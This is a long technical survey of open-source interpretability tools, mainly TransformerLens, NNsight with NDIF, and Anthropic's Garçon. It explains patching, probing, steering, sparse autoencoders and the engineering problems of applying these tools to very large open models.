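# Open-source interpretability tools built on small open models, and how far they carried over to larger systems

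## What the tools do, and why model size matters

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any text, how likely each possible next word is. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such a network between input and output. Researchers record the numbers it computes internally, change some of them, and see how this affects the text it produces. They do much of this with free, open-source software. TransformerLens and NNsight are libraries for reading and changing a model's internals. SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into more readable parts. Gemma Scope is a large set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained and published for its Gemma models.

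People developed most of this software on small open models. "Open" here means open-weight, so anyone may download the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it. "Small" means that the model fits on one graphics processor (GPU), which covers everything from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to models of about ten billion parameters. The ambition always extended beyond small models. In a 2021 paper quoted at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering transformers would explain current safety problems and perhaps help people anticipate those of powerful future models. The largest open models now have trillions of parameters, so that ambition depends a good deal on carryover, meaning the use on larger models of code, interface designs, methods or skills that people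 first developed on small ones.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, and a short prompt can show how a transformer works. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome".

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a large table, the embedding matrix. In a mid-sized model that vector has several thousand numbers. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that passes up through the layers. Each layer adds to the total twice, once from its attention block and once from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update like this, leaving out some rescaling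 steps:

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l) + \text{MLP}\big(x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l)\big)$$

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then copies over a transformed version of the information at the relevant positions. The last token of the example is "in", whose own embedding holds nothing about Italy, so some head has to copy the landmark's information from the "Colosseum" position. The MLP then works on each token separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as adding that number times one fixed vector to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, "Rome"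 gets the highest score.

An activation is the vector that part of the model computes for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 10 or the output of one head. A hook is user code attached to a named point in the model. It runs when the computation reaches that point, and it can read or replace the activation there. Replacing an activation to see the effect on the output is called an intervention. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) gives an example on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Given the prompt "The truth is the", a hook in layer 16 sets three of the MLP's neurons to 10 at the last token, which flips the meaning of the output, for instance from "truth" to "lie". The hook takes about six lines of ordinary PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks.

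### Patching, probing and steering

Activation patching is an intervention that replaces an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that location carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The researcher repeats this at other locations across the model.

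The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that using activations from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model keeps the language of the prompt, and that swapping between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate the part that picks the fact to recall. Setting activations to zero, which researchers call ablation, disturbs all of these parts at once.

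Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two attention heads do the same job, corrupting one changes little because the other still works, but restoring either one brings the answer back.

Patching on factual prompts typically shows information moving from the subject's tokens in early layers to the final token in later ones. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Meng and colleagues in which a model places the Space Needle in Seattle. Early MLP layers retrieve the fact at the landmark's tokens, and attention later carries it to the final token. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same shift in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but on a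 different task, in which the model had to repeat the subject of an earlier sentence.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activations without changing the run. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran 39,585 place names from around the world through Meta's Llama-2 models, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from it. On places outside the training set, the probe explained 88 percent of the variance for the 7-billion-parameter model, 90 percent for the 13-billion one and 91 percent for the 70-billion one. So the Colosseum's rough position can probably be read from the activations, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it to produce "Rome". Some of the geography may also come from the probe itself. When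 they kept a whole country out of the training set, the error for the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common method is to take the average activation on one kind of sentence, subtract the average on a contrasting kind, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. Adding a Paris-minus-Rome direction might well make the model complete the Colosseum prompt with "Paris". If the multiple is too large, the model might also complete prompts unrelated to landmarks with "Paris".

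### What a sparse autoencoder is for

Many neurons are hard to interpret individually because they respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions.

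A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to recover those directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and must rebuild each activation from only a few entries. Each entry is called a latent, or a feature when it has a readable meaning. Ideally, the activation at "Colosseum" would break down into a few latents that a person can label, perhaps one for ancient monuments and one for Italian places. Researchers could then patch, probe or steer with those latents instead of the raw vector.

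Researchers are again asking whether dictionaries are needed, which matters because dictionaries take more compute to train as models grow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), from the company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reported that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons write as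 well as what activates them, and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

The sparsity result looks less favorable in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and allowed each the same 2.9 percent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number per token rose about twentyfold. This doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons are readable, but it means larger models have more to read for each token, with or without a dictionary.

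### What changes with size

Researchers have to load a model into GPU memory before they can experiment on it. Each parameter usually takes two bytes (16 bits), so the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model need 2 GB. The table compares the memory each model's weights need with the 80 GB on a high-end research GPU such as Nvidia's A100 or H100. The last row is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

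| Model | Parameters | Weights at two bytes each | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 0.3 percent of one |
| 9-billion model | 9 billion | 18 GB | less than a quarter of one |
| 70-billion model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405-billion model | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| One-trillion model | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 70 |

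These minimums leave almost no room for activations, gradients or a dictionary. A common server holds eight GPUs, or 640 GB, so a 405-billion-parameter model needs a second machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues see a leap in engineering difficulty beyond about 70 billion parameters. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory, but the experiment then runs on a slightly different model.

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers hold many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. K3 activates 16 out of 896. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the router may pick any of the experts for the next token.

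The experiments also take more computation on larger models. A patching sweep runs the model once for each location it tests. On a six-token prompt, patching the residual stream at every layer and token takes 72 runs on GPT-2 small (12 layers) and 480 on Llama-2 70B (80 layers). Each run on the larger model needs roughly 560 times the arithmetic, so the full sweep needs nearly 4,000 times as much. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest fast approximations for large models, such as attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of many patches from a few runs. Zhang and colleagues advise checking the top candidates afterwards with real interventions.

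Dictionaries are harder to build for larger models because those models are wider. The residual stream has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2 7B and 8,192 in Llama-2 70B. Saving those numbers for a billion tokens at one layer of the 70B model takes about 16 terabytes. According to Zhang and colleagues, a dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many latents as the model's width, and an autoencoder needs one matrix to encode and one to decode. At 16 times the width, that is about 0.5 billion parameters per layer for the 7B model and 2.1 billion for the 70B model. At 128 times, the 70B model would need 17 billion parameters for one layer, which is more than the total in many of the models on which people learned the technique.

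A model that doesn't fit on one GPU has to run on several, and engineers commonly divide the work in four ways, often in combination. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights across several GPUs that compute in step. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a consecutive block of layers and passes the activations along. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the experts the router picked. Data parallelism runs complete copies of the model on different inputs.

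Splitting a model across GPUs complicates the use of hooks written for one GPU, where the whole activation is always available. Under tensor parallelism, a hook inside an MLP can access only the neurons on its own GPU. Under pipeline parallelism, layers 10 and 60 may be on different machines, so an experiment that involves both has to work across machines. These setups need code to gather the pieces and put the changed values back. Large models also tend to have new architectures. Kimi K3 has a feature called Attention Residuals that alters how information flows between layers, so software written for models that simply add each layer's output to a running sum may need changes even when there is enough memory.

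### What can carry over, and to which systems

Code, interface design, methods and skills can each carry over from small models to larger ones. If someone has patched the Colosseum prompt on GPT-2 and can do the same on a far bigger model using the same library with little change, the code has carried over. If the library doesn't work with the larger model's GPU setup, an engineer may write a new one that keeps its named hook points and its store of saved activations, which carries over the interface design. A laboratory may use neither the code nor the design and still copy the method, which is to run two matched prompts, swap an activation between them and measure the change in the logits. Recipes for training autoencoders are also methods. Someone who learned to recognize a misleading patching result on GPT-2 can use that skill in a job where none of the software is familiar.

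A claim that interpretability tools "scale" needs to specify what scaled, such as a method or a software library. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the same regression on models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which is good evidence that a method carried over but not evidence about any library.

"Larger system" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a very large open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 405B or Kimi K3. Kimi K3's weights became available for download on 28 July 2026, according to the Chinese technology news report *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (36氪, 2026). The obstacles to studying such models are memory and engineering, and anyone who can pay for the hardware can repeat an experiment. Cammarata, who is not part of Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, says he and his colleagues found similar neurons in that model, but the measurements in the paper by Tigges and colleagues come from the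 35-billion-parameter model.

A larger system can also mean a production model, one that a laboratory serves to customers, usually with closed weights. These include the most capable systems: Kimi itself ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Customers use such a model through a programming interface. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues complain that these interfaces give no access to activations or gradients, which leaves nothing for a hook to attach to. Outsiders therefore cannot run the open tools on production models, and the evidence about these models comes from what the laboratories choose to publish.

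Such publications can show that a method worked on a production model, but they seldom show whose code was used, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. A paper with a laboratory's name on it may also not be about that laboratory's products. Shone and Dunlap's posts appeared on Anthropic's alignment blog, but their experiments use open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B. testingthewaters raises the same problem about Goodfire's neurons, saying that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to their models with non-public architectures, although it seems reasonable to expect some of the work to transfer directly.

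## TransformerLens: one interface for many models

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022 for people who study small models without a laboratory's resources, but he took its interface from Garçon, a private tool Anthropic had built because some of its models were too big for one machine. The earliest carryover in this toolchain was therefore an interface design that moved from large models to small ones.

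### Garçon: hooks on a model spread across machines

In 2021, researchers often examined a small model's internals by loading it in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, and attaching PyTorch hooks to the layers. In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write that they saw no obvious way to do the same with a model that needs more than one computer, so they kept the notebook and moved the model to a server. The researcher gives the server a name and the location of a saved model, and the server detects the configuration and the number of GPUs. The notebook then connects to the server, sends text and gets logits back.

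The model on the server has named probe points, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`, which marks the outputs of the MLP neurons in layer 4. The researcher writes a short Python function, attaches it to a probe point and sends it to the server along with the text. Elhage and colleagues call this function a probe, but it is an ordinary hook, not a trained classifier. It receives the activation at the probe point and can return a replacement; otherwise the model keeps the original. A three-line function can switch off a neuron. The team borrowed this return convention from PyTorch's hooks, so part of Garçon's interface had come from notebook work on small models.

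The function also receives a save context, an object on the server where it can store results for the notebook to collect later. This is clumsier than running the model once and picking out any activation afterwards, but Elhage and colleagues accepted the inconvenience because saving everything from a large model would produce an enormous amount of data. In Llama-2 70B, a later open model, the residual stream alone comes to 1.3 MB per token across the 80 layers, or 2.7 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens. Garçon saves only what a hook selects, and the hook can reduce the data first. For example, if the researcher needs only the length of each vector, the hook can compute it on the server and save one number instead of 8,192.

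A save context also keeps its contents from one run to the next. Anthropic's researchers used this to find the texts that activate each neuron most strongly. A hook on each MLP layer kept the ten highest activations so far and updated the list while the server processed up to millions of examples. The notebook then collected only the finished lists. Sending back the full activations for every example would have been orders of magnitude slower.

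The server runs one process per GPU. One process, rank 0, listens for requests from the notebook and broadcasts each one to the others. All the processes execute the request essentially in lockstep, and a gather operation returns the results to rank 0 if the notebook needs them. Hooks in layers 10 and 60 may run on different machines, but the researcher writes them as if the whole model were in one place.

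Garçon took only about 1,000 lines of code because Anthropic already had software for running models across many GPUs. Anyone without such software would have had much more to write. Elhage and colleagues describe their implementation as closely tied to the company's model code, and they offer other laboratories advice on building something similar. By December 2021, their team used Garçon for essentially all of its interpretability work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook, partly because the model stayed loaded on a long-running server and new experiments could start without waiting for it to load.

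### An open version for notebooks

Nanda, who helped write the article on Garçon, later left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. In the TransformerLens README, he recalls his frustration with the open-source tools available. There was excellent software for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals. He wrote his own library, originally called EasyTransformer, according to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*. He credits Garçon's interface for the library's core features, and Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah for showing him what good infrastructure can do for exploratory research.

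Hooks in TransformerLens follow the same convention as Garçon's, and researchers attach them to named places in the model called hook points. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda calls this design "shamelessly inspired" by Garçon's probe points. He left out the server, the broadcasting and the gathering because running GPT-2 in a free online notebook requires none of them. He wanted the time between having an idea and seeing the result to be as short as possible, and he argued that people could solve many important open problems with a small model.

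Small models also let Nanda reverse one of Garçon's design decisions. A single call in TransformerLens, `run_with_cache`, runs the model and saves every activation in a cache, where researchers can look up any of them by name afterwards. Elhage and colleagues had decided against this kind of access in Garçon. On GPT-2 small, it takes very little memory. The attention patterns, meaning the weights that each head gives to the tokens it reads from, come to about 157,000 numbers for a 33-token sentence. Llama-2 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, so a 4,096-token text produces about 86 billion numbers, or 172 GB at two bytes each. Nanda warns about this memory use in the demo notebook and shows how to save only chosen activations and stop the run at an early layer. Researchers who move to a larger model therefore end up choosing what to save before the run, as they did with Garçon.

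### HookedTransformer: every architecture in one implementation

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens use HookedTransformer, a single implementation of a GPT-style transformer that can be configured to match many slightly different models. To load a model, TransformerLens downloads its weights from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running them. TransformerLens then renames and reshapes the weights to fit HookedTransformer, which runs the model without using its original code.

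Because the library contains all the code for a model's computation, Nanda could put a hook point around every activation. Standard PyTorch hooks give access only to a layer's inputs and outputs, so they can miss activations computed midway through an attention block, such as the attention pattern. Hook points also have the same names in every model. `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is the first layer's attention pattern in both GPT-2 and Llama, so an analysis written for one model should run on another with only the model's name changed.

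An ablation takes a few lines of code. In the demo, Nanda zeroes the output of one step in one of the twelve attention heads in GPT-2 small's first layer. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token, rises from 3.999 to 5.453 on a 33-token sentence. After the run, the library removes the hook that made this change. PyTorch hooks otherwise stay attached, and a forgotten one will alter the next experiment without warning.

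### A worked example of patching

Nanda's main demonstration of patching uses two prompts that begin "After John and Mary went to the store". The clean prompt continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". The corrupted prompt has "John gave" instead, so the answer becomes "Mary". He scores each run by the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". GPT-2 small scores 4.276 on the clean prompt, which means it gives "John" about 72 times the probability of "Mary". On the corrupted prompt it scores −2.738, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John".

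The experiment runs the clean prompt once and caches its activations. Then it runs the corrupted prompt again and again, each time with a hook that overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one token with the clean value. Simplified, the hook looks like this:

```python
def patch(activation, hook):
    clean = clean_cache[hook.name]
    activation[:, position] = clean[:, position]
    return activation
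```

With 12 layers and 17 tokens, counting the start marker that the library adds, the sweep takes 204 runs. To make the results easy to compare, Nanda rescales each patched score $d$:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d - (-2.738)}{4.276 - (-2.738)}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. A patched score of 0.769, for instance, would be a recovery of 0.5.

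The two prompts differ only in the name before "gave". Patching that position before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean one, so the recovery there must be 1, which researchers can use to check their code. In the early layers, patching helps restore "John" only at this position. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 then copy the information to the final token, and after that, patching the final token restores "John".

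### Rewriting the weights to make them easier to read

HookedTransformer also changes a model's weights when it loads them. The changes remove things that get in the way of analysis without affecting the predicted probabilities. The project's notes, *Further comments*, give the algebra, most of which concerns layer normalization.

GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream every time a component reads from it. It subtracts the mean of the token's 768 numbers, divides by their typical size, multiplies each number by a learned weight $w$ and adds a learned bias $b$. The result goes straight into a matrix $W$ with its own bias $B$. If $\hat{x}$ is the stream after the subtraction and the division, then

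$$(\hat{x} \odot w + b)\,W + B \;=\; \hat{x}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big) + \big(bW + B\big)$$

The library computes the two brackets on the right once and stores them in place of $W$ and $B$, which is called folding. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 3 on the fifth number in the stream, and the normalization doubles that number first. The neuron's real sensitivity is 6, which is the weight the researcher sees after folding.

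After folding, the division is the only nonlinear step in the normalization. It scales everything in a token's stream by the same factor, so researchers can usually treat that factor as a constant and the rest as a sum of contributions from different components. The approximation gets worse when the component under study makes up a large share of the stream.

Centring relies on the subtraction of the mean. If a component adds the same amount to all 768 numbers, every later component that reads them subtracts it, so it can't affect the output. The library removes this shared part from all the matrices that write to the stream, and does something similar to the final matrix that produces the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a head that did so would seem to support "John" by 5 without making it any more likely. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing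 module*, centring makes such components less likely to mislead someone working out how much each one contributes to an answer.

The last default step concerns value vectors, which hold the information that attention heads copy between tokens. Some models add a fixed bias to these vectors. A head takes a weighted average of them, and the weights always sum to 1, so the bias adds the same constant to the head's output whatever the text is. The library moves these constants from all the heads $h$ of a layer into one bias for the whole layer:

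$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_h b_V^{h}\, W_O^{h}$$

Each head's output then contains only what depends on the text.

Parts of this processing depend on details of GPT-2. Llama and many other recent models use RMS normalization, which doesn't subtract a mean, so the centring that goes with folding has to be turned off for them. Processing also makes a HookedTransformer's activations differ from the original model's, so a probe fitted to one set may not work properly on the other.

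### Why the design strained

Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding new models the biggest problem with the first two versions. For each new architecture, a developer had to rewrite its computation inside HookedTransformer, convert the weights and check the result against the original. Support lagged behind the field, and requests for particular models piled up. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families when it came out.

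Any difference between the rewritten model and the original could also be a bug, often one that doesn't cause a crash. Llama models, for example, encode a token's position by rotating the vectors from which attention heads compute their relevance scores, and a constant called the rotary base sets the speed of the rotation. Version 2.8.1 corrected that constant for the Llama 3.1 models, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. With the wrong value, a model can still write text, but a researcher who patches it is studying a slightly different model. The same release added a tool for comparing logits. According to the notes for version 2.9.0, a number of models now behaved more like they do in Hugging Face's library. A reader of *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* ran into a smaller problem when TransformerLens overwrote a constant in the model's normalization layers,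 so the code this reader posted for loading the model resets it manually.

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens had some support for larger models. HookedTransformer could split a model across several GPUs, an option that the notes for version 2.14.0 describe as much more robust but still experimental, and version 2.15.0 improved compatibility with Llama 3.3 70B. However, much of the research in the README's gallery was on very small models, including a four-layer transformer with no MLPs and a GPT that plays the board game Othello.

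Few people maintained the library compared with how many used it. Bryce Meyer, the software engineer who introduced himself in *TransformerLens 2.0*, asked on Manifund, a site for funding such projects, for money to fix the architecture problem. He wanted $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A commenter there counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta's researchers and from safety organisations such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The creator of ARENA, a training course in the field, called the library invaluable. Nanda, who by then hadn't been involved for a while, paid for two months.

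### Version 3.0: wrapping the original model

Meyer designed the new system, and Jonah Larson, who took over as primary maintainer in February 2026, released it as version 3.0 on 17 April. Its central part is TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's own code for a model and adds hook points to it. An adapter handles the differences between architectures by mapping the original model's parts onto a small set of general components such as embedding, attention and MLP.

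For GPT-2, the adapter records that the token embedding is in `transformer.wte`, the list of layers in `transformer.h` and the final matrix in `lm_head`. When a user asks for the model, the library loads it from Hugging Face, picks the adapter that matches its architecture, translates settings such as the number of heads into its own terms and registers the hook points. Some adapters need more than a list of names. GPT-2's code computes the query, key and value vectors for attention in a single multiplication, and the bridge separates them so that a researcher can change one kind without changing the others.

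The hook points have new names, which follow one pattern throughout the model. The table lists some of these names for the first layer of GPT-2 small, with the size of each activation for a 33-token text. The sizes come from TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*.

| Activation | Name in versions 1 and 2 | Name in version 3 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.0.hook_in` | 33 × 768 |
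| Attention pattern | `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | unchanged | 12 × 33 × 33 |
| Output of attention | `blocks.0.hook_attn_out` | `blocks.0.attn.hook_out` | 33 × 768 |
| Output of the MLP | `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.0.mlp.hook_out` | 33 × 768 |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.0.hook_out` | 33 × 768 |

The old names still work, and the functions for caching and hooking haven't changed, so a typical notebook needs little more than a new loading call. The TransformerLens migration guide lists weight processing as the biggest change in behaviour. The bridge leaves the weights as they are, and its activations match Hugging Face's. Anyone whose analysis relies on folding and centring has to switch on a compatibility mode. HookedTransformer remains available throughout version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* announces that the next major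 version will remove it.

The bridge launched with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with the 200 Meyer gave for version 2. Coverage has grown quickly since, partly because AI now helps to write the adapters. The commit history in the project's repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as co-author of a long series of new adapters from mid-2026. The bridge now covers more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families, according to the README. Some of these, such as Mamba, aren't transformers.

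Wrapping a model still involves some re-implementation, because the bridge often has to recompute attention to expose the attention pattern. For ERNIE 4.5, a model family from the Chinese company Baidu, this recomputation at first used Llama's way of rotating vectors. The logits differed from the original model's by as much as 13.6, nearly twice the gap between the clean and corrupted scores in Nanda's patching example. Contributors fixed the error, which was the kind of bug the bridge was supposed to prevent.

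For more unusual architectures, the adapter leaves a whole block to Hugging Face's code, which keeps the model faithful but gives researchers fewer places to attach a hook. For example, the adapter for MiniMax-M2, a mixture-of-experts model with more than 100 billion parameters, leaves the entire block of experts to that code, so researchers can hook the block as a whole but not the neurons of one expert. Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, so this restriction is likely to matter most to people who want to use TransformerLens on large systems.

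The bridge also can't start a run from a middle layer. Hugging Face's code controls the loop over the layers, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* lists the option as not implemented. A patch at layer 60 doesn't change the earlier layers, but each run of a sweep must recompute them.

### Larger models under the bridge

At release, the bridge had no supported way to split a model across GPUs. Larson had dropped the old option and planned to replace it within about three months. The function that loads a model now accepts a number of GPUs, a memory limit for each, or a full plan of which part of the model goes on which device, and the repository includes a test harness for multi-GPU loading. The migration guide still describes the problem as unsolved, but it is older than the function's reference documentation. Users can also load a compressed model through Hugging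 Face and pass it to the bridge.

The library relies on Hugging Face's loader to split the model, normally by putting whole layers on different GPUs. A hook therefore still receives the complete activation, and no code has to gather pieces as it does under tensor parallelism. This arrangement is slow because each GPU has to wait for the one before it.

TransformerLens can split a model across the GPUs in one machine. By default, the bridge loads weights at four bytes per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes 280 GB, or four 80 GB GPUs. Users can choose two bytes instead, but even then Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3 are too big for a server with eight such GPUs. Garçon could already split models across several machines in 2021, which TransformerLens still can't do.

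Meyer also wrote in the funding request that the bridge would load any PyTorch model, on Hugging Face or not, once someone had configured a single file, and that this would make interpretability research possible in closed environments. A laboratory could in principle write a private adapter for its own model, but if the model ran across several machines, the laboratory would still have to supply the software that connects them, as Anthropic did for Garçon.

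Most of the models the library supports have never gone through its tests. In July 2026 contributors counted 15,585 supported models on Hugging Face, and the project had verified 1,109 of them, about 7 percent. The tests compare the bridge's output with the original model's and check the hooks and the quality of the generated text. In that round, the contributors used ordinary processors and tested models of up to about 10 billion parameters. For families with no member that small, such as MiniMax-M2 and Llama 4, they tested miniature models with the same architecture, often with random weights, and listed the full-sized models as pending larger hardware.

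Testing a miniature version of a model can miss serious errors. Trinity, a model family from Arcee, passed its tests in miniature, but when contributors ran a real 6-billion-parameter Trinity model in compatibility mode, its loss was 10.87 instead of 2.34. Trinity normalizes the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, so the weight folding in compatibility mode changed what the model computed. The contributors turned folding off for that architecture.

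## NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric: running experiments on remote models

TransformerLens users must provide their own hardware, so most of them can't run the largest open models. Bau (2024) estimated in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that most academics can't do research on models beyond about 100 billion parameters. David Bau's group at Northeastern University has funding from the US National Science Foundation to run such models as a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with the group's Python library, NNsight. NDIF runs it inside a model on a supercomputer and sends back the results.

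Anthropic's Garçon also ran the model on a server, but it was private software, and each user needed a separate running copy of the model. NDIF lets unrelated users share one copy, so its developers needed a way to describe an experiment separately from the program that runs the model.

### Writing an experiment down as a graph

Most interpretability code puts the hooks and the code that runs the model in one program. This causes no problems with GPT-2, but when a model is spread over many GPUs, every researcher has to fit hooks around the software that distributes it, and another group has to rebuild the whole setup to repeat the work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues instead store the experiment as a separate object, called an intervention graph, which a program can save to a file or send to another machine.

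The definition starts from the model's own computation graph, $C = (V, A, E)$. The variable nodes $V$ are values, such as the activations of one layer. The apply nodes $A$ are operations, and in NNsight each corresponds to a PyTorch module, such as an attention block or a single matrix. The edges $E$ run from a value to the operations that use it and from an operation to the value it produces. The graph has no cycles, so a computer can always run the operations in order.

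An intervention adds a second, smaller graph $C' = (V', A', E')$ with its own values and operations, and two sets of edges that connect it to the model:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \qquad\qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The edges in $\mathcal{G}$ are getters, which carry a value from the model to an operation in the experiment. The edges in $\mathcal{S}$ are setters, which carry a value from the experiment back into an operation in the model. The complete intervention graph is the union of all these small graphs. Interleaving means running their operations at the right moments of the model's computation.

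The combined graph must have no cycles, so for any getter $(v_i, a'_j)$ and any setter $(v'_k, a_l)$ of an intervention, there must be no path from $a_l$ to $v_i$ in the model, and no path from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$. Suppose someone reads the output of layer 20, doubles it and writes it into layer 10. Layer 20's output depends on layer 10, which would now depend on layer 20's output, so neither could be computed first. Copying from layer 10 to layer 20 is allowed. To write layer 20's output into layer 10, a researcher has to run the model twice, saving the value in the first run and writing it in the second.

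### From "truth" to "lie"

The paper's main example is the three-neuron edit of Llama 3.1 8B that turns "truth" into "lie". Slightly shortened, the NNsight version looks like this:

```python
model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
down = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    down.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
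```

The first line downloads the model's configuration and builds a skeleton with every module and the shape of every matrix, but no weights. A laptop can hold this even for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The second line picks out the last matrix of the MLP in layer 16. Its input is the neuron activations, so this is the place to change a neuron.

In the version of NNsight that the paper describes, `down.input` is a placeholder inside the `with` block, because the model hasn't run yet. Any operation on a placeholder adds a node to the intervention graph. The assignment therefore adds a getter for the neuron activations, an operation that sets three of them to 10 at the last token, and a setter that passes the changed activations to the matrix. The graph has no cycles, as required, because the model computes the activations before it uses the matrix. The next line adds a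 getter for the model's output and marks the value to be saved. Without `save()`, NNsight frees each value as soon as no other operation needs it.

Nothing runs until the block ends. If the model is on the researcher's own machine, NNsight then attaches ordinary PyTorch hooks to the modules used in the block, runs the model once with the recorded operations interleaved, and removes the hooks. A researcher can also test the block first with fake tensors, which have a shape and data type but no values. This catches a wrong index before the request joins a queue on a remote server.

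### The same code on Llama 3.1 405B

To use Llama 3.1 405B, the researcher changes the model name in the first line of the code. The researcher also has to find the right neurons again and update the layer and neuron numbers, because neuron 394 of layer 16 in the larger model has no connection with neuron 394 in the smaller one.

With `remote=True`, NNsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF's web server, which puts it in a queue. A router passes it to the requested model using Ray, a library for running Python programs across many machines. Tensor parallelism splits the 405-billion-parameter model into shards. Shard 0 receives the graph and forwards it to the others. Once every shard has the complete graph, they start the run together.

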